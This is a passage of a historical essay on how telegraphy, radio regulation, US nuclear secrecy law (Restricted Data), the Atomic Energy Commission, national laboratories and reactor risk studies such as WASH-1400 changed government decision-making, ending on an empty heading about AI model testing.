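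Britain had one of the world's busiest telegraph networks but no seat in Paris, because private companies ran its lines. It joined the union after the state bought out the inland companies under an 1868 law. The United States left its telegraphs in private hands and stayed outside the union for decades. The telegraph gave all these countries a reason to coordinate, but state ownership led countries to join the union. The ocean cables remained mostly private, as Müller and Tworek describe. Mann, drawing on other historians, argues that the cartels of cable companies, which divided the world's markets among themselves, had more influence than governments.

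The International Telegraph Union moved decisions in its field from foreign ministries to technical officials. Under the treaty its members signed at St Petersburg in 1875, telegraph officials could revise the detailed regulations and the charges at periodic conferences without diplomats having to renegotiate the treaty. The treaty lasted until 1932, while the regulations changed repeatedly. This way of making decisions was not entirely new, since the states along the Rhine had set up a joint commission for river traffic in 1815, before anyone had a working electric telegraph.

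### Radio interference and the licence

Two nearby radio stations on the same wavelength interfere with each other, sometimes so badly that a listener can understand neither, whereas two telegraph companies can run their wires along the same road without trouble. A radio operator can therefore harm people with whom he has no dealings, which gave governments a reason to decide who could transmit.

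The first international dispute over radio was about monopoly. The Marconi company leased its equipment to ships along with its own operators, and it told the operators not to exchange messages with ships that used a rival system. In 1902 this policy prevented the German emperor's brother, sailing home from New York, from sending a message of thanks to President Theodore Roosevelt. Germany called a conference the following year, and a larger one in Berlin in 1906 produced the first International Radiotelegraph Convention. The convention required coastal stations to exchange messages with ships whatever equipment they carried, gave distress calls priority and set standard wavelengths for public messages. The telegraph union's office in Bern administered it, so governments did not need to create a new body.

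The United States Senate approved the convention only in April 1912, shortly before the Titanic sank. The Radio Act of August 1912 then required every transmitting station to have a federal licence and restricted amateurs to short wavelengths, which engineers at the time thought nearly useless. But the Act required the secretary of commerce to license any qualified applicant, so licensing worked much like registration.

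Licensing under the Radio Act of 1912 worked while most stations belonged to ships, the navy and hobbyists. Broadcasting began in earnest in the early 1920s, and by the end of 1922 there were more than 500 stations. Secretary of Commerce Herbert Hoover kept some order by assigning wavelengths and hours, mostly with the industry's consent. A court ruled in 1923 that he could not refuse a licence, although he could choose the wavelength. Hoover had allowed the Zenith company's Chicago station only two hours a week, and the company then moved it to a wavelength that the United States had left to Canada. In April 1926 a federal court held that the Act gave him no power to punish Zenith for the move. The Justice Department agreed in July that he could not enforce limits on wavelength, power or hours. Over the next seven months, about two hundred new stations went on the air and existing ones changed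 wavelength or raised their power. In many places listeners could hear little but whistles.

Congress responded with the Radio Act of February 1927, which created a five-member Federal Radio Commission modelled on the commissions Congress had already set up for railroads and trade. The commission could refuse a licence unless the station would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", and licence holders had to give up any claim to own their wavelength. The Act transformed the government's role by letting a federal body decide who could broadcast.

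The interference explains why Congress acted, but it does not show that radio required a commission. The airwaves had been fairly orderly until the rulings of 1926, so the immediate cause was a gap in the law, which the courts might have filled instead. In November 1926 an Illinois judge ordered a new station to keep its signal away from an established station's wavelength, much as a judge might protect a landowner from a trespasser. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that enforceable, tradable property rights of this kind would have dealt with interference without a regulator choosing among broadcasters. Nobody has tested the idea on a whole country's early radio, and Coase's critics could reply that it would have given the best wavelengths to whoever arrived first.

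In Britain, the Post Office had licensed all radio transmitters since 1904, and in the 1920s it allowed only the BBC to broadcast. The BBC became a public corporation in 1927. Every country needed some way to stop radio signals from interfering with one another, but a ministry, a public monopoly, a commission or perhaps a court could provide it, and each country mostly used the kind of institution it already had.

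### Broadcasting to foreign publics

An ambassador speaks to the host government, which can expel him if it dislikes what he says. Radio let governments speak to people in other countries without going through their governments. In November 1917 the new Bolshevik government in Russia tried to bypass the other warring governments by sending wireless messages, addressed "to all", that called for peace. Few people outside telegraph offices and newspapers could receive them. By the 1930s millions of households had radios, and short waves, which reflect off the upper atmosphere, could carry a voice between continents.

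Moscow began regular broadcasts in foreign languages in 1929. Nazi Germany built a large short-wave service after 1933, and Italy began broadcasting in Arabic from Bari in 1934, increasingly attacking British rule in the Middle East. In a 1936 League of Nations convention, governments promised to stop broadcasts that incited people in other countries to war or revolt. Germany, Italy and Japan did not join, and the League had no way to enforce it.

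Britain responded to Italy's Arabic broadcasts with its own Arabic service, which the BBC opened in January 1938 at the government's request. The government paid for the service, and the BBC edited the news. On the first day, the BBC reported that a Palestinian Arab had been hanged by order of a British military court. Foreign Office officials complained that accurate news could still harm Britain with the people it was trying to win over, while the BBC's managers thought that listeners would stop believing a station that left such news out. The Foreign Office, which was used to telling its envoys what to say, now depended for part of its work on journalists who did not take its orders.

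## Nuclear knowledge that is secret from the moment it exists

Governments had mostly kept secrets by guarding their own papers, as Secretary of State Seward did in 1866 when he used a code to protect a message he had written. In 1946 the United States made almost everything about nuclear energy secret by law, including discoveries by people who had never worked for the government.

### Secret unless released

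Under ordinary classification in the United States, information stays open until an official with the authority to classify it judges that its release would harm national security and marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The rules come from presidential orders and cover only information the government owns or controls.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on three subjects: the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material (chiefly the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction), and the use of that material to produce power. The only exception was data that the new Atomic Energy Commission had decided "may be published without adversely affecting the common defense and security". Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that information fitting the definition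 is Restricted Data from the start, without any official having to classify it. People therefore call it "born secret" or "born classified".

| | Ordinary classification | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| What makes information secret | An official's decision | Its subject |
| Whose information the rule covers | The government's | Anyone's |
| What happens if no official acts | It stays open | It stays secret |

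A chemist who uses textbooks to work out a cheaper way to enrich uranium can legally have the idea but may break the law by telling a colleague. Under the 1946 Act, she would have faced up to ten years in prison for telling someone if she had reason to believe that the information would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign country. If she meant to injure the United States, a jury could recommend death. Quist adds that, without a security clearance, she might not be allowed to keep her own notes. The current ban, in the United States Code section *Communication of Restricted Data*, still applies to anyone who has such information, "lawfully or unlawfully".

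### From the scientists' bill to the secrecy clause

Nuclear secrecy began with physicists in the United States who, fearing a German bomb, agreed in 1940 to withhold papers on fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. One unpublished paper reported that carbon would work well in a reactor as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. German scientists measured carbon themselves, got the wrong result and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

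However, the silence in the journals also hinted at the secret work. In 1942, a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed that the leading names in the field had stopped appearing there, according to a 1980 report on nuclear secrecy by the House Government Operations Committee. He concluded that the Americans had made the work secret and urged Stalin to start building a uranium bomb.

After Hiroshima, many scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, campaigned against secrecy. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes their argument that there was "no secret to be kept". They said Soviet physicists could discover the same facts themselves, so secrecy would delay them only slightly, while American science would suffer without open discussion. Leo Szilard, who had led the voluntary silence of 1940, told the Senate in 1945 that secrecy had even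 delayed the American bomb. He said compartmentalisation, the rule that researchers may know only what their own task requires, had kept his colleagues from seeing early on that they could produce enough uranium for a weapon.

The scientists helped defeat a bill that the Army's lawyers had drafted, and Senator Brien McMahon offered a more liberal one in December 1945. Its "Dissemination of Information" section left basic science free and allowed restrictions only on technical methods. Roughly speaking, a physicist could have published the fact that a reactor makes plutonium, but the commission could have restricted instructions for extracting it. Congress found it hard to separate basic science from technical methods.

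*Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein 2013) recounts how the politics then changed. In February 1946 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada to the press. Groves did not think the ring had learned much, but the leak badly weakened the opponents of secrecy. In April the Senate committee renamed McMahon's section "Control of Information", dropped the distinction between science and technique, and added the Restricted Data clause. Its members wanted the commission to enforce secrecy without the power to declare things secret, so they put the definition in the statute. Wellerstein thinks the reasoning was bad and the result is probably unconstitutional. By then the scientists' movement had lost momentum, and its members mainly wanted a law that kept the military from running everything.

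The committee conceded in its report that the secrets were facts of nature and that "the book of nature is open to careful, painstaking readers". President Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946.

The Army's defeated bill would have let the commission write secrecy guidelines and classify its documents much as the Army and Navy did. The scientists who fought that bill therefore ended up with a stricter secrecy law. The bomb gave Congress a strong reason to protect nuclear information, but the idea of making it secret from the moment it existed came more from a spy scare and an awkward compromise over the law's wording.

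### Clearances and declassification

Because nuclear information was secret by default, it had to be reviewed before anyone could publish it. In January 1947 the commission inherited hundreds of thousands of wartime documents and a review system designed by the Manhattan Project's scientists. Expert reviewers compared each document with a written guide. More than a year passed before a substantial amount of information became public. In August 1948 the commission lifted restrictions on mathematics, instruments, and most research in physics and biology. It kept them on weapons, the fission process, and the properties of elements above number 90, which include uranium and plutonium. Anyone who wanted access to restricted information needed a clearance, for which the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) looked into the person's "character, associations, and loyalty".

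By 1953 companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology with allies. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 served both aims. It barely changed the definition of Restricted Data, adding the design of weapons to their manufacture and use, but it made release easier. The commission could now declassify data if release posed no "undue risk", whereas the old test had ruled out any adverse effect. If the Department of Defense agreed, the commission could also move information about the military use of weapons into a new category, later called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information remained secret, but officers could see it with an ordinary military clearance. The commission also introduced a limited "L" clearance for less sensitive data, alongside the full "Q" clearance, and in 1955 began giving companies permits to use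 Restricted Data for civil purposes.

Critics wanted Congress to reverse the default. Oscar Ruebhausen, a New York lawyer, proposed in 1953 that nuclear data should be "born free" except in specific fields such as weapons, and an expert panel made a similar recommendation in 1956. The commission replied that under ordinary classification the military could decide for itself to keep reactor technology secret, whereas the Act gave most such decisions to a civilian agency. Congress left the default in place. It had also considered, but never enacted, a clause ending Restricted Data's protection after three years unless officials renewed it.

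### Secrets from open sources

The statute was unclear about whether it covered information that private citizens produced. In 1947 the Attorney General thought that it did, but suggested that Congress remove any doubt by adding the words "whatever the source or origin". Congress did not act on this suggestion.

Nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, had already raised the problem. In late 1945 they studied prewar journals and the government's published history of the project, and worked out the principle of implosion, in which explosives squeeze the bomb's core until it can sustain a runaway chain reaction. The Nagasaki bomb used this design, which was still secret. When the scientists sent their book to the War Department for review, Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, advised the department not to comment.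 Officials could not tell the scientists exactly what to delete without confirming that it was correct. Groves still insisted that they remove the section on bomb design, and they agreed. The book's contents were out of date by the time it appeared in late 1948.

Others complied too. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article by the physicist Hans Bethe at the commission's request and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped their research on gas centrifuges, which can enrich uranium in small plants that are easy to hide. The commission spent years drafting a regulation for such private data, but the Justice Department doubted its legal basis and the commission never issued it. Instead it signed "no-fund" contracts, under which a company accepted secrecy rules without receiving any money. Since everyone cooperated, no court had to decide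 whether the law applied to private citizens.

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check the accuracy of an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The department had taken over the Atomic Energy Commission's secrets. Howard Morland, a freelance writer who opposed nuclear weapons, had written the article without a clearance, using published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The department replied that parts of it were Restricted Data but that the magazine could publish a rewritten version. The editors refused and decided to print the original. On 9 March the government obtained a temporary court order against publication, and on 26 March Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction.

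The press lawyer James Goodale (1979) pointed out in *‘Born Classified’* that the government's theory required it to prove only that the information fitted the statutory definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the Act required. Under that theory, the government did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information.

American courts very rarely forbid publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and some justices stressed that Congress had passed no law allowing such an order. The government argued that the Atomic Energy Act was such a law, since it allowed courts to stop violations before they happened. The magazine replied that the Act banned communicating or disclosing Restricted Data but did not mention publication, and that a law giving courts power over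 the press had to be worded more clearly.

Warren accepted that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He compared publishing it to printing troop movements in wartime and saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. The case depended heavily on how certain the harm had to be. In the 1971 case, Justice William Brennan had written that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause the disaster. Warren wrote only that the article "could possibly" provide enough information to speed up another country's work, which seems well short of Brennan's standard.

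The case ended before the appeals court ruled, so it set no binding precedent either upholding the injunction or striking down the law. In August 1979 Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent members of Congress and several newspapers a letter containing much the same information. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on 16 September, three days after the appeals court heard arguments, and the government abandoned the case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. According to Wellerstein, the appeals judges had been sceptical that something derived from readily available information could be a secret.

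The government still claims the power to restrict privately produced nuclear information. In June 2001 the Secretary of Energy declared that some privately produced information about SILEX, a method of separating isotopes with lasers, was Restricted Data. A 1998 regulation had required the secretary or deputy secretary to make such decisions personally and in writing. The department had therefore brought back, for private information, the kind of official decision that the 1946 Act was supposed to make unnecessary.

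### What overseers and downwind residents could not learn

The 1946 Act created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and gave it a legal right to know what the commission was doing. Other members of Congress voted on defence budgets without knowing how many bombs the country had. The government did not publish the current size of its stockpile until 2010.

Even a committee with investigators could be denied information. While the House Government Operations Committee was studying *The Progressive* case, the Justice and Energy departments refused to answer its questions, and it had to postpone its findings. In September 1980, after a settlement, the court released about 95 per cent of the secret papers, so most of them had evidently not needed lasting protection. The refusal is weaker evidence about the secrecy law itself, because departments often decline to discuss pending lawsuits of any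 kind.

Judges also deferred to government claims of secrecy outside the nuclear field. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in it, without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures but apparently contained no important secrets.

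Scientists without clearances had difficulty checking official claims. The patent lawyer Theodore Kenyon told Congress in 1957 that nobody outside the declassification office knew for certain what information was open, so outsiders dared to publish only what they knew was out of date. Secrecy could thus discourage people from publishing even what the law allowed.

Residents near the test sites had the most at stake. On 1 March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll dropped radioactive ash on Marshall Islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The commission did not publish a general account of such fallout until February 1955. It could not stop people from collecting fallout, however, and by then Japanese scientists had analysed the ash from the boat. Their results gave physicists abroad clues to the bomb's design.

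Officials sometimes used secrecy for reasons unrelated to foreign enemies. A commission memorandum of April 1947 told staff to withhold documents on human experiments if they might upset public opinion or lead to lawsuits. In Utah, ranchers sued over sheep that had died after the 1953 tests, and lost in 1956. The judge who had ruled against them found in 1982 that the government had deceived his court by withholding evidence, but an appeals court reversed him.

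The Restricted Data clause was probably not the main cause of this concealment. Records of a sheep's radiation dose reveal little about how to build a bomb, and officials could hide them through ordinary classification or by not mentioning them. The clause may have made concealment easier, since outsiders had little chance of showing that a secret document about weapons tests ought to be public.

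### Secrecy without the clause

Britain built nuclear weapons without making a whole field of knowledge secret from birth. Wellerstein notes that British nuclear information comes under the Official Secrets Act, the country's general secrecy law. A separate 1946 Act restricted what people could reveal about atomic plants, but it was narrower than the American law.

British overseers were no better informed. A small group of ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, and Parliament learned of the project only in May 1948, from a brief answer to a question. After a reactor caught fire at Windscale in 1957, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full report of the inquiry, which became public three decades later. A government could evidently keep nuclear matters from its legislature and citizens without a rule that made the information secret from the moment it existed. The American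 clause mainly added a government claim to control what private citizens worked out for themselves.

Even that claim had a partial counterpart outside the nuclear field. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the United States can forbid inventors to disclose the contents of their patent applications, and in April 1978 it issued such an order to George Davida, a professor who worked on cryptography. But an official had to issue that order, whereas Restricted Data is secret without one.

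Historians disagree about how lasting the change was. In *Bomb Power* (2010), Garry Wills argued that the Manhattan Project became the model for a permanently secretive government under a much stronger presidency. Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021) describes a system that scientists, officials and activists contested from the start and partly dismantled. The record of declassification supports Wellerstein's account. Officials once expected never to release the secret of implosion, but they declassified it in 1951 to use as evidence at the spying trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. By the 1960s other countries had learned to build bombs, and the treaty against their spread relied more on controlling materials than on controlling information.

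But the government also reversed some of this dismantling. After India's 1974 nuclear test, officials concluded that they had released too much, and in 1981 Congress let the Department of Energy restrict some information it had already declassified. The definition of Restricted Data has also outlasted the commission that first administered it. Wills therefore seems right that the legal break endured, though Wellerstein points out that in practice the government has usually treated Restricted Data as one more level of classification.

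Of the four marks of transformation, legal powers changed the most on paper, but the government could rarely use its new power against people who refused to cooperate. Changes in who made decisions had more effect. In 1940 physicists decided for themselves whether to publish, but after 1946 they needed the commission's permission for work on fission or weapons. The commission also learned more, because inventors had to send it a full description of any invention useful for making bombs or fissionable material, unless they had described it in a patent application. Legislators, judges and residents near the test sites knew less, and had to get their facts from the agency whose conduct they wanted to check.

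Secrecy also made the commission's decisions harder to contest. A steamboat inspector who revoked a licence in 1853 had to give his reasons in writing. In 1947 William Stephens, who led the Pennsylvania scientists, asked the commission exactly which passages it objected to and why. The commission did not send its final reply until February 1948, when it told him that the book departed "in several respects" from what he had agreed with the Army in July 1946.

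## The Atomic Energy Commission and the national laboratories

Besides guarding secrets, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned the country's enriched uranium and plutonium, the plants that made them and the laboratories that designed the bombs. Unlike the railroad commission, which regulated companies it did not own, the AEC judged the safety of its own reactors. From 1954 it also had to regulate a private industry that it was trying to create.

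### A commission that owned its industry

On paper the AEC resembled the Interstate Commerce Commission, with five members and the same three statutory grounds for removing them. Its ownership powers were new. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the commission the only lawful owner of any plant that could produce enough fissionable material for a bomb within a reasonable time. It also gave the commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country, including material that private researchers had lawfully produced, though they were entitled to compensation. Hospitals and universities could borrow small amounts.

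The Act moved control from the Army to civilians, but the armed forces kept some influence. An officer had to head the division for military applications, and a committee of officers could take its objections to the president through the secretaries of War and the Navy. In Congress, a single Joint Committee of nine senators and nine representatives received every bill on atomic energy.

The federal government had owned industrial facilities before. The Tennessee Valley Authority had produced electricity from federal dams since the 1930s, and companies had run government-owned munitions plants during the war. When Congress decided in 1946 who should take over the atomic project, the Army had already spent about $1.9 billion on it, so public ownership was partly the easy course. The bomb better explains why Congress banned private ownership altogether, which it had not done for dams or munitions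 plants.

### Public laboratories with private employees

The AEC did most of its work through contractors. When it took over in January 1947, it inherited about 4,000 civilian government employees and 38,000 contractor employees. At a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, the government pays for the buildings and equipment and decides the main programmes, while a university or company hires the staff and manages the work. The arrangement began during the Second World War, when the Army needed university scientists quickly and many of them did not want to become soldiers or civil servants. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* describes the modern version as a type of research centre that supports a federal agency's mission.

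The 1946 Act required contractors who produced fissionable material to report to the commission, follow its safety rules and accept frequent inspections. But visiting inspectors learn less about a laboratory than its staff do, and the contractors employed nearly all of the staff.

After the war, the future of the wartime laboratories was uncertain. Many scientists left Los Alamos after Japan surrendered, and its staff shrank to well under 2,000. The Army kept the sites running while Congress argued, and in July 1946 it turned the University of Chicago's wartime reactor group into Argonne, the first national laboratory. Brookhaven followed in 1947, on a former Army camp on Long Island, because universities in the north-east wanted a reactor that none could afford alone.

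Hoddeson (2004), reviewing *The National Labs*, Peter Westwick's history of the laboratories from 1947 to 1974, notes that historians of science had mostly studied universities and industry instead. Westwick treats six laboratories (Los Alamos, Brookhaven, Argonne, Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Livermore) as a system whose members competed for work and took up new subjects when their old ones ran out. For example, the AEC decided at the end of 1947 to concentrate reactor development at Argonne, but Oak Ridge found other reactor projects and remained a reactor laboratory for decades.

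Los Alamos cost about $74 million from its founding to the end of 1945, or roughly $1.3 billion in today's prices. By the mid-2020s it spent about $5 billion a year and employed more than 17,000 people. The Department of Energy now owns seventeen national laboratories.

### Promoter and regulator

A dual mandate is a duty laid on one body both to promote a technology and to regulate it. The AEC faced a similar conflict before any law gave it that duty, because it needed plutonium from its reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, and also had to decide whether they were safe. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, describes how a committee of outside experts under the physicist Edward Teller proposed a rule for keeping people away from reactors:

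exclusion distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

Under the committee's rule, nobody should live within a radius, in miles, of one-hundredth of the square root of a reactor's power in kilowatts, which came to five miles for a 250-megawatt reactor. Some of the resulting zones extended beyond even the huge Hanford site. The committee then asked General Electric, which ran Hanford, for foolproof safety devices. The company never found any, and the AEC kept the reactors running.

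The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to build nuclear power stations and made the growth of the industry a national goal. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute the hurry to develop nuclear power mostly to the Cold War. Forecasters saw no immediate need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared losing prestige if Britain or the Soviet Union developed it first. The AEC now had to build weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from it. Its promotional programme offered companies research in its laboratories and a seven-year waiver of the usual fuel charge. A company could therefore seek a safety licence from the same agency that was subsidising its reactor.

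Officials worried about regulating too much as well as too little. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby warned that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The AEC licensed each plant in two steps. It granted a construction permit if it had reasonable assurance that the plant could run safely at the site, and an operating licence once the company had built the plant and met the safety requirements. This gave engineers time to settle open questions during construction, but it was harder to refuse the operating licence after the company had paid for the plant.

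The weakness showed almost at once. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which can make more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC granted a construction permit that August, although its outside safety advisers had reservations about the design. Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, protested, and the next year Congress required the advisers to review every power reactor and publish their reports. Labour unions sued over the permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and caused a partial meltdown, which released no significant radiation outside the plant.

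The Joint Committee supervised the AEC's dual mandate to promote and regulate nuclear power, but it shared the commission's enthusiasm for promotion. Anderson's protest suggests that the committee could restrain the AEC, but more often it pressed the commission to move faster. In 1956 two committee members, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, proposed that the AEC build six power stations itself, each of a different design. Congress narrowly rejected the bill.

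### Critics on the commission's payroll

In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a private society, tested theories about boiler explosions by bursting boilers in a quarry, but no private society could run comparable tests on a nuclear reactor. Before 1954 it could not lawfully own enough nuclear material, and afterward cost and secrecy rules still kept most people out. As a result, most of the people who could judge the risks of nuclear power worked for the AEC, its contractors or the companies it licensed. General Electric and Westinghouse, which sold most of the early American power reactors, also managed AEC laboratories. According to an account published by the National Academies, Captain Hyman Rickover moved the work on submarine reactors from Argonne to laboratories run by those two companies.

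This position proved awkward for John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at the Livermore laboratory in California. Radiation limits at the time allowed the public an average dose of 0.17 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year from sources other than medicine and nature. In 1969 they estimated that this dose would cause 16,000 extra cancers a year if every American received it, and they later doubled the figure. The AEC replied that power stations exposed people to only a tiny fraction of the limit. This was true, but it was also a reason to lower the limit, and in 1971 the commission proposed much stricter guidelines for reactor emissions. The next year a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that the full dose would probably cause about 6,000 cancer deaths a year. This was far below the Livermore estimate but high enough for the committee to call the limit needlessly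 loose.

The laboratory took away most of Tamplin's staff. He called this a reprisal, which the laboratory denied. The episode supports opposite conclusions about whether the AEC tolerated dissent. The agency paid for research that embarrassed it, and its critics stayed employed long enough to publish, but other scientists at the laboratories could see that the critics had suffered for it.

The same happened with reactor safety. If a large pipe breaks, an emergency system has to flood the reactor core with water before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, the water failed to reach a model core. The AEC opened hearings on the emergency system in 1972, where the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opposed the commission's proposed rules. Much of the group's best evidence came from engineers at the AEC's own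 laboratories who doubted the official calculations. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, shared some of their concerns. He later recalled Holifield telling him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg lost his post soon afterwards.

### The split of 1974

The Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 abolished the AEC. Its regulators became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), while the laboratories, the weapons programme and reactor development went to a new energy agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Congress abolished the Joint Committee the same year.

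The disputes over safety had badly damaged trust in the AEC, but the timing of its breakup also owed much to the oil embargo of 1973, after which President Nixon wanted one agency to develop every source of energy. Reactors did not require a single agency to both promote and regulate them, since Britain created a separate inspectorate for civil nuclear power stations in 1960, after the Windscale fire. Congress also gave a dual mandate to the new aviation regulator in 1958, telling it to promote air travel as well as make it safe. It removed the promotional duty only in 1996, after an airliner crashed in Florida.

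The split transformed civil nuclear regulation by changing who decided whether a reactor could run. It changed little at the weapons plants, where the Department of Energy still oversees the safety of its own operations. An independent board has advised the department since 1988 but cannot give it orders. The NRC continued to buy research from the laboratories, which now belonged to a department that promoted nuclear power.

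### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

The laboratories and their contractors also developed methods that could expose mistakes in the regulators' assumptions. Early regulators asked designers to protect a reactor against a list of "credible" accidents, such as a burst pipe, and relied on engineers to judge what was credible. This approach did not show how often such protection would fail.

WASH-740, an AEC report of 1957, estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people. It gave no calculated probability, and some of the experts consulted for it refused even to guess. In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update, hoping that newer safety systems would improve the results. But reactors had grown, and the estimated consequences were worse. A contractor then estimated the chance of a catastrophe at between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion a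 year. At the lower probability, a reactor could run for hundreds of thousands of times the age of the universe before such an accident. The AEC did not believe it and decided not to publish the update.

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see it. The AEC refused but promised a new study. It decided to go ahead, and a few months later the Joint Committee requested the study at the suggestion of Saul Levine, an AEC official on loan to the committee. In March 1972, as Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC adviser Stephen Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT whom the commission had recruited to lead the work. Rasmussen proposed to calculate the chance of each chain of failures that could cause a serious accident and add up the results. Levine directed the study with him. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) puts the cost of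 the work at $3 million over three years. The NRC published the final version in October 1975 as WASH-1400.

The study relied on fault trees, which engineers had used for the Minuteman missile. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. If several parts must all fail, and their failures are independent, the analyst multiplies the probabilities. If any one failure is enough and the probabilities are small, the analyst can add them to get an approximate total.

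Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. Two pumps can each supply emergency water, but both draw it through one valve. Each pump fails one time in 100, and the valve sticks one time in 10,000. In the left-hand column below, the pumps fail independently. In the right-hand column, one pump failure in ten has a cause, such as a maintenance error, that disables both pumps.

| | Independent pumps | Shared cause in 1 of 10 pump failures |
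|---|---|---|
| Both pumps fail | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| Valve sticks | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Emergency cooling fails | 0.0002 | 0.00118 |
| Pipe breaks and cooling fails | Once in 5 million years | Once in about 850,000 years |

Each pump is as reliable as before, but the accident is about six times as likely because a single fault can now disable more than one pump. Analysts call this a common-cause failure. The AEC attributed much of the error in the 1960s figures to the difficulty of estimating how likely such failures were.

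### What critics and later accidents showed

WASH-1400 put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. This was higher than many engineers had expected, but the study also found that most meltdowns would do much less harm than earlier reports had suggested. Its executive summary made reactors look very safe by comparing them with hurricanes and air crashes. AEC chair Dixy Lee Ray had already told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Critics objected that the study's probabilities, unlike poker odds, were highly uncertain. The NRC acknowledges that some AEC officials had wanted fault trees to prove that reactors were safe. Opponents pointed out that NASA had used fault trees in the 1960s and then backed away from them because the numbers were so uncertain.

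The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the Reactor Safety Study as a whole. That year, after a congressional hearing, the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Their 1978 report endorsed its method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". Bartel reports that they found the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, examined only two reactors, and dealt poorly with fires, earthquakes and human error. In January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Policy Statement on Reactor Safety Study* and withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary.

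The power industry's research institute disagreed about the numbers. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study had probably overstated the risk, and that any understatement was by a factor of less than four. The institute had an obvious interest in the answer, but its claim is compatible with the Lewis report's finding that the estimate was very uncertain, since such an estimate could be too high or too low.

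Two months after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The main pumps had stopped, the backup pumps supplied no water because of a maintenance error, and a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. American power reactors had by then run for about 450 reactor-years. If WASH-1400's estimate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years was right, the chance of seeing one so soon was about 2 per cent. The accident is only weak evidence against the estimate, because it was a single event and the core melted only in part. WASH-1400's list of dangers was more useful than its total probability, because it had found that small coolant leaks were more dangerous than engineers had thought, and Three Mile Island was an accident of this kind.

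The method gradually helped the regulator learn more, though much of the knowledge came from the laboratories. WASH-1400 also identified the loss of all electrical power as a serious danger, and the NRC issued a rule on it in 1988. In 1995 the NRC formally endorsed wider use of the method. To fill the gaps that Lewis's group had found, it paid Livermore to study earthquakes and Sandia, another weapons laboratory, to study fires and human error.

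### Livermore as a check on Los Alamos

In 1952 the AEC opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, largely because Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. Each laboratory then had the expertise, the clearances and a strong motive to find faults in the other's designs. This became more important after 1992, when the United States stopped nuclear testing. The laboratories' directors now assess the weapons every year, and teams from one laboratory review the other's work.

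The laboratories can catch each other's design errors, which few outsiders could do. But they use much of the same test data, have the same owner and depend on the weapons budget, so they are less likely to question beliefs they share, such as their view of how many new weapons the country needs.

### The Genesis Mission and tests of AI models

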